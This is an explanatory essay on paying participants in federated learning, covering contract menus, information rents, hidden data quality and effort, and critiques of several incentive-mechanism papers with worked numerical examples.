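# Paying for Federated Learning: What Contracts, Auctions and Reputation Systems Assume about Information

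## What does a federated-learning server know about the participants it pays?

Federated learning trains a machine-learning model on data that never leave their holders. Phones, hospitals or companies each train a copy of the model on their own records, and a central server combines the copies into one. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) coined the name at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind language models that learn from what people type and image models that learn from the photos on people's phones. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey by researchers from 25 institutions, Google was using the method for its Gboard keyboard by 2019. Apple was using it for its QuickType keyboard and the voice classifier behind "Hey Siri". Other groups had proposed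 it for drug discovery, insurance risk and medical images.

Taking part in federated learning uses computing power, bandwidth and time, so whoever runs the server may have to pay participants. Here *server* means the party that coordinates the training and pays, and *participant* means a device or organisation that trains on its own data. (Other names in the literature are task publisher, aggregator or principal for the server, and client, data owner, worker, edge node or agent for the participant.) The server needs good data and honest work, but it has agreed not to inspect either.

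### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the server picks some participants and sends them the current model and a program for training it. They run the program on their own data and return the results, which the server uses to update the shared model. In federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues introduced, each participant makes one or more passes over its data with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps, each meant to reduce the model's error on a small batch of samples. The participants send back their new parameters, and the server averages them, weighting participant *k*'s by *n<sub>k</sub>/n*, where *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number of samples that participant holds and *n* is the total.

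Suppose one participant has 1,600 samples and another has 400, so their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If a parameter ends up at 0.50 in the larger participant's copy and 1.00 in the smaller one's, the new shared value is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.60. Averaging works better when all participants start the round from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points, the resulting model performed badly. When the two models shared a starting point, their average had a lower error on the full training set than either model alone.

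At the end of this round the server holds two sets of parameters and two sample counts, 1,600 and 400, which were reported by the participants, not counted by the server. If the smaller participant reports 4,000 instead of 400, its weight rises from 20 to 71 per cent, and its pay may rise too. In *Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning*, a survey of payment schemes, Tu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) call such self-reporting the most straightforward way to measure a contribution. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, Zeng, Zeng and colleagues (2021) found that many schemes measure contribution by data size alone. In some systems the server sees even less, because they use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

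### Who takes part, and at what cost

In *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks*, Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019) model the time and energy a mobile device uses to take part. Training time is the number of processor cycles per sample, times the number of samples, divided by the processor's clock speed. Energy use is proportional to the number of samples and to the square of the clock speed, so doubling the speed halves the training time and quadruples the energy. Uploading the result takes additional time and energy, which depend on the wireless link and not on the number of samples. Whether training or uploading uses more will vary. McMahan and colleagues expected phones to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less, and regarded computing as essentially free by comparison.

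Besides using battery power, taking part risks exposing private information, according to *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, 2025). The paper adds that the benefits come late, are uncertain and go to everybody in the system. *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (Procaccia, Shao and Shapira, 2025) starts from the same imbalance. Each update is a burden on its contributor but improves the model for all, so every participant has a reason to let the others do the work.

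How much the server can find out about participants depends on whether they are devices or organisations. In the *cross-device* setting they are phones or other small devices. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude: a population of a million to ten billion devices, of which the server uses 50 to 5,000 in any one round, for 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a model, and the server has no identifier with which to call it back. In each round, 5 per cent or more of the phones are expected to drop out, for instance when the battery runs low or the wi-fi fails. Designers limit the burden on the phone's owner by training only while the phone is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and the large phone systems in use don't pay participants.

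In the *cross-silo* setting, the participants are organisations such as hospitals or banks. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes that there can be as few as two, and *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) puts the usual number at no more than a hundred. The server knows each participant by name. Participants are almost always available, and each can take part in every round.

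With millions of phones, a server can know quite accurately how costs are distributed across the population while knowing nothing about the phone it is about to hire. Five hospitals are too few to give a useful distribution, but the server knows who they are and can learn about each one over a long relationship. Unlike phones, organisations may also be competitors. A bank may fear that its data will help a rival that contributes little and receives the same final model. For this reason, Avent and colleagues thought incentives particularly relevant to the cross-silo setting, where the participants are organisations. Zeng and colleagues nevertheless found that most incentive studies dealt with devices and only a few with organisations.

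### Hidden types and hidden actions

Economists distinguish two kinds of information that a buyer can lack. A *hidden type* is a fact about a participant, such as its cost or the quality of its data, that the server cannot see before hiring it. A *hidden action* is something a participant does after being hired that the server cannot see, such as choosing how much data to train on. Hidden types lead to *adverse selection*, in which the server's terms attract the wrong participants or overpay the right ones. Hidden actions lead to *moral hazard*, in which the server pays for work that a participant skipped or did badly. Rasmusen's (2005) textbook chapter *Moral Hazard* gives the example of an employer, who faces moral hazard when it knows a worker's ability but not their effort, and adverse selection when the worker knows their own ability but the employer does not. Economists do not use these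 labels uniformly, as Rasmusen warns, and neither do papers on federated learning.

The breadth of a participant's data is a good example of a hidden type in federated learning. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *A Contract Theory based Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning*, measure breadth by drawing a ball around each sample in the space of possible inputs, calculating the share of the space the balls cover, and averaging that share over all radii. Their experiment with handwritten digits had ten types of participant, from the narrowest, with 1,000 samples and a coverage score of 0.790, to the broadest, with 16,000 samples and a score of 0.835. The broadest type had sixteen times the data but less than 6 per cent more coverage, so a server could know exactly how many samples a participant held and still know little about their breadth. Participants may also misjudge the breadth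 of their own data. In the same paper, a model reached 93 per cent accuracy in local training but only 46 per cent on the server's test, a gap that Tian and colleagues attribute to the difference in coverage.

Such gaps are normal because data in federated learning are usually *non-identical*, meaning that their distribution differs between participants. In an example from Avent and colleagues, photos of kangaroos come from Australia or from zoos.

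Whether a participant trained at all is a hidden action. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) treats it as a yes-or-no choice in which the participant either trains its local model or sends in an update of zeros or random numbers. Tian and colleagues allow any level of effort between 0 and 1, with a cost proportional to its square. Halving effort then saves three quarters of the cost, which makes partial slacking tempting.

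The server has trouble telling from a single update whether a participant has poor data or made little effort. In Tian and colleagues' model, the chance that a submitted model passes the server's test is data quality multiplied by effort. A participant with a quality of 0.8 that works at half effort therefore passes 40 per cent of the time, as does one with a quality of 0.4 that works at full effort. *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* (2022) also says free-riding is difficult to prevent because both the collection of data and its cost are private to the participants.

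### A small example with two costs

We can use simple numbers to measure how much the server loses by lacking information about participants. In the general framework of Zeng and colleagues, a participant's profit is its payment minus its cost, which depends on how much it contributes and on its type. The server's profit is the value of all the contributions minus all the payments.

Let one unit be 100 training samples, and let *s* units from one participant be worth 8√*s* to the server. Returns diminish, so the server needs four times the data from a participant to get twice the value. Half of the participants have a cost of 1 per unit and the other half have a cost of 2. Each participant's cost is its hidden type, and all the data are equally good.

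The model here assumes that cost is proportional to data, although a real participant also has a fixed cost for each upload. It also assumes that the value of several participants is the sum of their separate values, although the value of one contribution depends on the others. McMahan and colleagues saw diminishing returns from adding participants beyond a certain point, and in Procaccia and colleagues' model the benefit depends on who supplies each sample as well as on the number of samples. Participants can also be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Zeng and colleagues illustrate a method of dividing credit with three participants who are worth 5, 10 and 15 alone and 100 together. The model adds up separate values so that the server can deal with one participant at a time.

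Begin with *complete information*, the benchmark case in which the server knows every participant's type. Suppose also that participants do the work they agree to, since complete information about types does not by itself make actions visible. The server can now make each participant a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The offer has to satisfy *individual rationality*, the condition that no participant is worse off for taking part, so the least the server can pay for *s* units from a participant with cost *c* is *cs*. This leaves the server with

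profit = 8√*s* − *cs*.

One more unit adds about 4/√*s* to the value and *c* to the bill. The server should keep buying until the two are equal. Setting 4/√*s* = *c* gives √*s* = 4/*c*, and so *s* = 16/*c*². This is 16 units when the cost is 1 and 4 units when it is 2. Trying out other quantities confirms it:

| Units bought | Value to server | Pay at cost 1 | Profit at cost 1 | Pay at cost 2 | Profit at cost 2 |
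|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 12 | 8 | **8** |
| 9 | 24 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 6 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 | **16** | 32 | 0 |
| 25 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 50 | −10 |

The server buys 16 units for 16 from a low-cost participant and makes a profit of 16. It buys 4 units for 8 from a high-cost participant and makes a profit of 8. The two types are equally common, so the average profit is 12 per participant. The server pays each participant exactly what the work costs them.

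Now suppose that the server cannot see the costs and posts the same two offers for anyone to take. A high-cost participant still accepts 4 units for 8 and breaks even, because 16 units would cost it 32 and pay only 16. A low-cost participant would also break even on the offer meant for it, but if it takes the other offer, it receives 8 for work that costs it 4 and keeps 4. The offers therefore fail *incentive compatibility*, the condition that each participant does best by choosing the terms meant for its type, or by reporting truthfully. The profit of 4 is an *information rent*, which a participant earns because the server does not know its type.

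Economists worked on this problem long before federated learning existed. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background survey for that year's economics prize, describes regulators who do not know a monopolist's production costs and must weigh the rent they leave it against the output they want from it. The survey also recounts Leonid Hurwicz's 1972 proof that, in a standard exchange economy, no incentive-compatible mechanism can be fully efficient while leaving nobody worse off for joining.

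### Three ways to pay

A server can offer a menu of contracts, each specifying an amount of work and a payment, and let each participant pick one or decline them all. If the terms are set correctly, each participant's choice reveals its type.

The server can hold an auction, in which participants name prices and a rule fixed in advance determines who gets the work and what they earn. According to Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya, federated learning usually uses a reverse auction, where the server is the buyer and low bids win.

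The server can instead keep a *reputation score* for each participant, a number based on past performance, and use it to select or pay participants. Participants don't have to declare their costs, but the score only works if they return under the same identity.

Four questions bring out how much each design takes for granted:

1. What must the server know beforehand? In Kang and colleagues' contract scheme it needs the cost formula, down to a constant for the energy use of the phone's chip, and a list of all the possible types.
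2. What do participants report? It may be a price, a data size, or nothing beyond their choice from a menu.
3. What must the server check afterwards? In Tian and colleagues' scheme it tests every submitted model, and pays only for those that reach a set accuracy.
4. Who holds a *prior*, meaning the probabilities that a server or bidder assigns to the possible types before dealing with anyone? In the example above, a prior would put one half on each cost.

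The last question is easy to overlook because papers often state a prior in half a sentence. Kang and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both assume that the server knows the distribution of types but not any one participant's type. In Kang and colleagues' model, the server learns the distribution from earlier observations, which leaves open how it observed qualities that the model treats as hidden. Bidders in an auction may need priors as well. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences distinguishes mechanisms in which telling the truth is best whatever the others report, so that no bidder needs to guess about its rivals, from mechanisms in which it is best only on average, given each bidder's beliefs about the others.

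## How does a menu of contracts deal with hidden costs?

A server that knows how common each type is, but not which participant belongs to which, can design its offers so that each type chooses the one meant for it. The two offers in the earlier example, 16 units for a payment of 16 and 4 units for a payment of 8, fail to do this because everyone chooses the 4-unit offer. The server's average profit then falls from 12 to 8.

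### The best two-item menu

One remedy is to raise the pay for 16 units until low-cost participants prefer that item. They can make 4 on the small item, so they must also make 4 on the large one, which requires paying them 20. The server then makes a profit of 12 from a low-cost participant and still makes 8 from a high-cost one, an average of 10.

The server does better still by shrinking the small item. That item pays 2 per unit, just enough to cover the high cost, but a low-cost participant who takes it spends only 1 per unit. A low-cost participant can thus make a profit of *s* from a small item of *s* units, and the server has to match that profit in the large item. Cutting the small item from 4 units to 3 loses the server only 0.14 on each high-cost participant, because profit is nearly flat around its peak, and saves it 1 on each low-cost participant. Each further one-unit cut loses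 more on high-cost participants but still saves 1 on each low-cost participant.

| Units in small item | Pay for small item | Pay for 16 units | Profit from high-cost participant | Profit from low-cost participant | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 17 | 6 | 15 | 10.5 |
| 1.78 | 3.56 | 17.78 | 7.11 | 14.22 | **10.67** |
| 3 | 6 | 19 | 7.86 | 13 | 10.43 |
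| 4 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 12 | 10 |

Adding one more unit to the small item, of size *s*, brings the server about 4/√*s* of extra value from a high-cost participant. It costs the server 2 in pay to that participant and 1 in extra rent to a low-cost one. The two types are equally common, so the optimal size is where 4/√*s* = 3, which gives √*s* = 4/3 and *s* = 16/9, or about 1.78. The large item stays at 16 units because the rent depends only on the size of the small one.

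Laffont and Martimort derive the general rule in *The Rent Extraction-Efficiency Trade-Off*, a chapter of their textbook *The Theory of Incentives*. The server buys from the high-cost type until the value of one more unit equals the high cost plus a surcharge. The surcharge is the gap between the two costs multiplied by the ratio of low-cost to high-cost participants, which is set by the server's prior. If three quarters of the participants had the low cost, the ratio would be 3 and the small item would shrink to 0.64 units.

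Each of the two types has one condition for individual rationality and one for incentive compatibility. At the best menu, some of these four conditions hold with equality, which economists call *binding*.

| Condition | Profit on own item | Profit on the alternative | Binds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost participant joins | 17.78 − 16 = 1.78 | 0 (staying out) | No |
| High-cost participant joins | 3.56 − 3.56 = 0 | 0 (staying out) | Yes |
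| Low-cost participant keeps to its item | 1.78 | 3.56 − 1.78 = 1.78 | Yes |
| High-cost participant keeps to its item | 0 | 17.78 − 32 = −14.22 | No |

The binding conditions have no slack, because otherwise the server could lower a payment and keep the difference. A low-cost participant is indifferent between the two contracts, so in practice the server would slightly raise the pay for the large one.

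The server's average profit is 10.67, which is 1.33 less than under complete information. Of this difference, 0.89 goes as rent to the low-cost half of the participants (1.78 each). Nobody receives the other 0.44, which is lost because high-cost participants now train on 178 samples instead of 400. Hewa Kaluannakkage and Buyya remark that contracts in server-run federated learning do more for the server than for collective welfare, and this cut in training is an example. Offering 16 units for 20 and 4 units for 8 would preserve all the joint gains, but the server would keep 10 instead of 10.67. The cut may also harm the model in a way the example ignores, because it treats all data as equally good. If high-cost participants own old phones and write differently from other people, the model learns less about how they write.

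Sometimes the server should exclude high-cost participants. Excluding them is never more profitable in the basic example, because the first few samples are so valuable. But suppose each upload also costs a participant a fixed 6. A server that knew everyone's costs would still hire high-cost participants, for a profit of 8 − 6 = 2 each. A server that doesn't know their costs would make 7.11 − 6 = 1.11 on each high-cost participant and pay 1.78 in rent to each low-cost one, so it earns more by offering only the large item.

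A more elaborate scheme would not beat the two-item menu. Suppose the server invited participants to send messages about themselves and answered each message with a quantity and a payment. Each of the two types would send the message that suited it best, and the server could have listed the two resulting outcomes as a menu from the start. Laffont and Martimort use this argument, known as the *revelation principle*, to show that a menu needs no more items than there are types.

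The server also has to stick to its menu. Once a participant has taken the small item, the server infers that its cost is 2 and would gain by offering it 4 units for 8 the next time. A low-cost participant who expects this can pose as high-cost and earn a profit of 1.78 now and 4 later, instead of 1.78 each time. This problem matters for schemes such as the one in *A Renegotiable contract-theoretic incentive mechanism for Federated learning* (Tan, Tang and Yu, 2025), where the server revises its type probabilities and terms halfway through training.

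### Data quality as the hidden type

Kang and colleagues applied the same method to mobile devices whose hidden type is the quality of their data. The server, which might run on a mobile network's base station, offers bundles that each pair a processor clock speed with a reward. Each participant chooses one and trains at that speed in return for the reward.

Their key assumption is that a participant with better data needs fewer iterations of local training. The type *θ* is larger for better data, and the number of iterations is *ψ/θ*, where *ψ* is a constant. The energy for one iteration, *E*, grows with the square of the clock speed. The participant's profit is therefore

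*R* − (*ψ/θ*) × *E* − upload energy,

where *R* is the reward and energy is counted in the same units as money. A participant who needs 5 iterations spends half as much on computing as one who needs 10 at the same speed. This is the two-cost example again, with the square of the clock speed in place of the units of data.

The server's profit is *ω* ln(*T*<sub>max</sub> − *T*) − *lR*, where *T* is the time the participant takes in one round, *T*<sub>max</sub> is the longest the server will tolerate, and *ω* and *l* are weights on speed and money. Good data and a fast processor both raise this profit by shortening *T*. The formula does not include the finished model's accuracy. Tian and colleagues criticise earlier contract designs on this point, saying they rarely consider how much a participant's data help the model to generalise.

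With ten types there are 10 conditions for individual rationality and 90 for incentive compatibility, since each type must prefer its own bundle to nine others. Kang and colleagues reduce these to ten conditions in three steps:

1. A participant with better data can take the bundle meant for the worst type and do the work more cheaply. If the worst type breaks even, nobody else loses by joining, so one individual-rationality condition is enough.
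2. Any menu that sorts participants must give better types higher clock speeds and higher rewards.
3. Each type then needs to be compared only with the type just below it. Call three types poor, middling and good. If the step from the poor bundle to the middling one pays enough to cover a middling participant's extra energy, it more than covers a good participant's, who needs fewer iterations. A good participant who has no wish to drop down one bundle therefore has no wish to drop down two.

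If the server keeps rewards as low as these conditions allow, no type gains by choosing a bundle meant for a type with better data. The extra reward for the next bundle up only just covers the extra energy its intended type would spend, and a type with worse data would spend more energy on the same step.

The rewards follow one after another. The lowest type receives exactly its energy cost, and every other type *n* receives

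*R<sub>n</sub>* = *R*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + (*ψ/θ<sub>n</sub>*) × (*E<sub>n</sub>* − *E*<sub>*n*−1</sub>).

In words, the reward is that of the bundle below plus what the extra speed costs the participant for whom the bundle is meant. The two-cost example obeys the same formula: 3.56 for the small item, plus 16 − 1.78 = 14.22 for the additional units at a cost of 1 each, makes 17.78. Rents accumulate on the way up, because each type keeps at least what it could have earned one step down. (As printed, the paper's reduced problem has every type breaking even, which would rule out any rent. The reward formula applies that condition to the lowest type only.)

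The server can now substitute these rewards into its profit and choose the clock speeds with standard optimisation software. It must then check that the speeds rise with quality. Kang and colleagues note that this holds when all types are equally likely. For other distributions, they use a further algorithm to correct any part of the menu where it does not.

### What the simulation can show

Kang and colleagues tested the menu in a simulation with 100 participants and MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They divided the participants into ten equally likely types and gave them local data with accuracies from 20 to 92 per cent. Participants of types 2, 4, 6 and 8 each earned the most on the bundle meant for their type and never made a loss. The server's profit fell when the best available data accuracy dropped from 98 to 78 per cent. The server made more from the menu than from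 a Stackelberg game, in which it moves first and each participant then chooses its best response, because the menu limits participants to a few bundles while the game leaves them free to optimise.

The simulated participants calculate their profits with the same formula Kang and colleagues used to build the menu, and they always choose the most profitable bundle, so the algebra guarantees that each type prefers its own. Checking this can expose a mistake in the derivation but cannot show how phone owners would behave. The comparison with the pricing game is more informative because the size of the gap is not obvious from the equations, but the result holds only for these parameters and this cost formula. The experimenters set the data quality themselves, and every type joins because its bundle covers its costs, so the fall in profit does not support Kang and colleagues' claim that their scheme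 attracts participants with good data. None of the three results measures the accuracy of a trained model.

Some evidence on how people respond to such menus comes from *Do sellers offer menus of contracts to separate buyer types?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2015), a laboratory experiment with 954 participants. It studied the mirror-image problem, in which a seller makes offers to a buyer whose type is hidden. In theory, hidden information does not reduce the joint gains when the buyer is of the good type but may reduce them when the buyer is of the bad type. The results largely agreed with the theory. The two-cost example has the same pattern, since low-cost participants supply the full 16 units and high-cost participants supply less. A phone owner would face a harder choice than a buyer who knows their own type, because the owner would first have to work out how many iterations their data need.

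### Why sorting needs a link between quality and cost

A menu can separate two participants only if they need different amounts of extra pay for the same extra work. If a menu offers items of 4 and 16 units, the additional 12 units cost a low-cost participant 12 and a high-cost participant 24. If the large item pays between 12 and 24 more than the small one, low-cost participants take the large item and high-cost participants take the small one. Economists call this difference in required extra pay the *single-crossing property*, because a curve of equally attractive offers for one type crosses such a curve for the other type only once.

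Now suppose that the hidden type is data quality, which is unrelated to cost. Half the participants have good data, half have poor data, and all can train at a cost of 1 per unit. The server would like 16 units from those with good data and 4 from the rest. The additional 12 units cost every participant 12. If the 16-unit contract pays more than 12 extra, everyone wants it, and if it pays less, nobody does. At exactly 12, everyone is indifferent, and the server learns nothing about their data from their choices.

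Matters are worse if good data cost more to use, as they might for a hospital that has specialists check every label before training. Suppose participants with good data have a cost of 2 per unit and the others a cost of 1. To get 16 units from the good ones and 4 from the others, the server would have to pay at least 24 more for the large item so that the good ones accept it, but at most 12 more so that the others don't take it too. No payment meets both conditions. Laffont and Martimort call this conflict *non-responsiveness* and show that it can force the server to offer everyone the same item.

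Kang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that training on good data takes less energy. This is plausible if participants train until they reach a set accuracy, because good data get them there sooner. But in federated averaging, participants make a fixed number of passes over their data, so good and poor data of the same size use the same energy, and a menu of clock speeds cannot separate them. The model also assumes that all participants have the same wireless conditions, and the simulation gives them the same amount of data. If batteries and electricity prices differ as well, a participant's choice reveals only its total cost. A participant with poor data and cheap electricity might then choose the same bundle as one with good data and expensive electricity.

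Quality can affect a participant's choice of contract through pay instead of cost. *Asynchronous Federated Learning with Incentive Mechanism Based on Contract Theory* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme in which the work costs every participant the same, but the server pays only for updates that pass a quality check. A participant's type is its chance of passing. If extra work costs 12, the server must promise 15 more to attract a participant that passes 80 per cent of the time, and 30 more to attract one that passes 40 per cent of the time. A promise between 15 and 30 attracts only the first participant.

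The sorting then depends on how well the check measures quality. Yang and colleagues' check compares each participant with others at the same quality level and rejects those whose score is more than three standard deviations below the level's average, or more than one if the average and the median are far apart. At most a tenth of any group can lie three standard deviations below its average. Participants whose chance of passing is assumed to be 40 per cent in the menu would therefore nearly always pass under the usual limit, and the difference in expected pay would mostly disappear. In a simulation with 100 participants, adding the menu raised the trained model's accuracy from 89.3 to 90.55 per cent, again with participants who signed the contracts meant for them.

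### What the server has to know and see

Kang and colleagues set the type probabilities themselves in their simulation, although the server is supposed to learn them from earlier observations. Tan and colleagues point out that the server may not know the distribution at first, and a wrong prior leads to contract items of the wrong size.

After a participant has signed, the server must be able to tell whether it delivered. Laffont and Martimort assume that a court could verify the quantity. In Kang and colleagues' scheme, the server refuses to pay participants who fail to finish or who misbehave, and blacklists them. Both penalties require the server to detect the violation. It can time an upload, but it cannot read the clock speed of a participant's phone. By the paper's formulas, a participant who trains on half the samples at half the speed takes exactly as long as one who does the full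 job and uses an eighth of the computing energy. The menu deals with hidden costs and leaves such hidden effort to other contracts, which pay according to results. A blacklist deters only participants who expect to come back under the same name.

### Paying more for the early rounds

The contracts described so far value a unit of work the same in every round. *Carpe Diem* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It builds on the finding that neural networks have *critical learning periods*, early phases of training in which poor or missing data do lasting harm to the final model, however much participants contribute later.

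Each item in their menu specifies an effort, a joining time and a reward. The reward is a fixed salary plus a bonus of *θ* × *h*(*t*) × *e*, where *θ* is the participant's capability, *e* is its effort and *t* is the round. The factor *h*(*t*) is 1 in ordinary rounds and 1 + *ϑ*/ln(2*t*) in critical ones, where *ϑ* is a constant that the server sets. If *ϑ* is 1, for example, the factor is 2.44 in round 1 and 1.33 in round 10. Effort costs ½*δe*², with *δ* a constant, so a participant's best choice is *e* = *θh*(*t*)/*δ*. It works harder the more capable it is and the earlier it joins. The rest of the derivation resembles that of Kang and colleagues, in that the lowest type breaks even and each other type is indifferent between its own item and the one below.

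To find the critical rounds, the server tracks a measure of the size of participants' gradients, which give the direction in which training adjusts the model. It counts a round as critical if the measure has grown by at least a set fraction since the previous round. In the experiments, that fraction was 1 per cent.

Nguyen and colleagues simulated 15 participants over 25 rounds and assumed that the first 10 rounds were critical. The server's profit was up to 7.2 per cent higher than with a contract that ignored timing, and up to 23.1 per cent higher than with a single price per unit of effort. They also trained image classifiers with 10 participants, and their scheme reached its target accuracy in about 20 rounds, compared with about 61 for a conventional one. Here they assumed that participants act rationally and that the best-endowed ones respond to the bonus by joining early. The experiment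 therefore measures how much good data at the start speeds up training, but doesn't test whether a bonus would attract the owners of that data.

One result from Nguyen and colleagues casts doubt on their benchmark. With a budget of 30 per round, the server's total profit was 311 when types were hidden and 266 when it knew them. They explain that the informed server spends its small budget on getting the most out of a few capable participants. But an informed server could always offer the same menu as an uninformed one, so the contracts they computed for it at that budget can't have been the best ones.

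Apart from timing, the usual assumptions remain. The server learns the distribution of types from market research or surveys, and its estimate stays fixed throughout training. Effort costs every type the same, so the contract separates types by multiplying each participant's bonus by its own *θ*, even if the participant takes an item meant for another type. Because *θ* is hidden from the server, paying this bonus would require some measure of what each participant really contributed. Nguyen and colleagues rely on blockchain records, which include the amount of data a participant used, the item it chose and a cryptographic fingerprint of its update. The fingerprint can prove that nobody altered the update after the participant sent it, but not that the update came from training, and Nguyen and colleagues assume that participants report truthfully.

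## How much does the server lose by knowing less?

In the two-cost example, a server that cannot see costs makes 10.67 per participant instead of 12, a loss of 11 per cent. *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information* (Ding, Fang and Huang, 2020) shows that a server can lose nothing by not knowing each participant's type, as long as it knows how many participants of each type there are. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) shows that a server that does not know the quality of participants' data can end up with no collaboration at all.

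### One index for cost and speed

In Ding and colleagues' model, each participant's cost per sample and upload time are hidden from the server. The server posts a deadline for each round and a menu of contracts, each pairing a number of samples with a payment. A participant that misses the deadline earns nothing. Training has to finish within a set total time, so a longer deadline means fewer rounds.

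The server tries to minimise

*γ*<sub>1</sub> × (1/√*X* + *t*<sub>max</sub>/*T*) + *γ*<sub>2</sub> × total payments,

where *X* is the number of samples processed over the whole training, *t*<sub>max</sub> is the deadline, *T* is the total time, and *γ*<sub>1</sub> and *γ*<sub>2</sub> are weights on error and money. The bracket stands for the error that remains in the model. It shrinks with more data and with more rounds, since *t*<sub>max</sub>/*T* is one divided by the number of rounds.

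Suppose the server hires a single type, with cost *θ* per sample and upload time *t*, and pays exactly what the work costs. It buys samples until one more would cost as much as the reduction in error is worth. Putting that quantity back into the formula gives the lowest total the server can reach with this type:

*G*(*θ*, *t*) = *γ*<sub>1</sub>*t*/*T* + 1.89 × *γ*<sub>1</sub><sup>2/3</sup> × *γ*<sub>2</sub><sup>1/3</sup> × *θ*<sup>1/3</sup>.

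The index *G* combines the two hidden characteristics into one number, and a lower number is better. Ding and colleagues simulated five types, with weights that make *G* almost exactly 675 times the sum of the upload time and the cube root of the cost. The types can therefore be ranked by that sum.

| Type | Cube root of cost | Upload time | Sum | Server's total if it hires only this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
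| A | 2.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 | 2,768 |
| B | 2.1 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 4,118 |
| C | 7.1 | 1.3 | 8.4 | 5,671 |
| D | 3.6 | 7.5 | 11.1 | 7,494 |
| E | 5.6 | 8.5 | 14.1 | 9,519 |

Type B is the cheapest and type C the fastest. Type A comes second on both counts and is the best overall.

A server with complete information hires only type A and pays it just enough to cover its costs. Mixing types doesn't help, because samples are interchangeable in this model and each participant's cost per sample is constant. For any deadline, the server should buy all its samples from the cheapest type that can meet it.

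### Why it can be enough to know the counts

Ding and colleagues' second server knows how many participants of each type there are, but not which participant belongs to which type. It can still post the offer meant for type A and let anyone take it, because only type A can meet the deadline without losing money. Type B needs 4 units of time to upload, and the deadline is 1.5. Type C is fast enough, but the price only just covers type A's cost, so type C would lose money. Types D and E would miss the deadline and lose money.

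The same holds for any set of types. A participant of another type could profit from the offer only if it were fast enough to meet the deadline and cheaper than the preferred type. Its type would then have a lower index, and the server would have preferred it. The second server therefore gets the participants it wants and pays no information rent. It needs the counts only to calculate how many samples to request from each participant.

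In the two-cost example the server does pay rent, because it values each participant's data separately and so wants some from both types. In Ding and colleagues' model the server pools all samples, and a single type can supply as many as it wants.

The result depends on that unlimited supply of participants. If there were only three participants of type A and each held few samples, the server might have to extend the deadline to admit type B as well. It would then serve two types, and the cheaper one would earn a rent. Ding and colleagues also assume that everyone's data follow the same distribution. If they don't, a model trained only by owners of fast phones could work badly for everybody else. Tu and colleagues mention a version of the contract for non-identical data, but only for the first two levels of information. They list the third as future work.

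The model also takes the participants' self-reported sample counts at face value.

### When the server knows only probabilities

The third server knows the total number of participants and the probability of each type. If it posts the offer for type A alone, there may be no participant of type A. When each type has a probability of 0.2, the chance of this is 0.8<sup>*N*</sup> for *N* participants, which is 0.33 for 5 and 0.004 for 25.

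Training without any data would cost this server about 41,900 in the simulation, fifteen times the total it can reach with type A. The risk of getting no data alone adds about 13,700 to the expected cost with 5 participants and about 160 with 25.

The best menu for the third server has no simple formula, because the server must average over every possible combination of types. Ding and colleagues therefore propose a simplified contract that makes one offer to a chosen group of types and nothing to the rest. The deadline must suit the slowest type in the group, and the pay must cover the most expensive one. A larger group lowers the risk of ending up with no data but makes the terms worse for the server.

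With three participants, Ding and colleagues' server serves types A, B, D and E and leaves out C, although C ranks above D and E on its own. A group's value depends on its worst cost and its worst upload time, and a lower total is better. The total is 14.1 (5.6 + 8.5) for A, B, D and E, compared with 14.6 (7.1 + 7.5) for A, B, C and D. In the simulation, the simplified contract did nearly as well as the best one, especially with many participants. As the number of participants grows without limit, the server can count on finding type A and the loss from knowing only probabilities vanishes.

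Ding and colleagues report that their contracts cut the server's cost by up to 73.72 per cent compared with a uniform contract. The uniform contract is a single offer that every type can accept, so its deadline has to suit type E and its pay has to cover type C's cost. Its pay of 7.1 and deadline of 8.5 add up to 15.6, compared with 4.1 for type A alone, and 1 − 4.1/15.6 is 73.72 per cent. The figure measures what the server gains by turning away slow and expensive participants, and it depends on the five types chosen for the simulation.

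They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 500 participants. The server's cost was 45.69 per cent lower than under the uniform contract when participants made 10 local updates per round, and 37.37 per cent lower when they made 50. This is stronger evidence than the simulation because it uses the error of a real model instead of a theoretical error. But it shows little about the effect of pay, because by the paper's formulas, payments under the best contract come to about 0.4 billion, on a scale where the total cost is more than a trillion. Nearly all of the saving must come from better training, since the shorter deadline leaves time for 500 rounds instead of 88.

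### When participants hide the quality of their data

Capitaine and colleagues studied a group in which the only reward is the trained model. A server collects samples from the members and trains one model, trying to maximise the members' total benefit. All members value accuracy equally and have the same cost per sample, but each hides the *bias* of its data. Bias is the largest gap, over all models in the class, between a model's error on the member's data and its error on the data that everyone cares about, so zero bias means perfectly representative data.

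A participant can always train alone. Part of its error then shrinks as it collects more samples, while another part is proportional to its bias and does not shrink. In a coalition, the shared model's bias is the average over all the samples used to train it.

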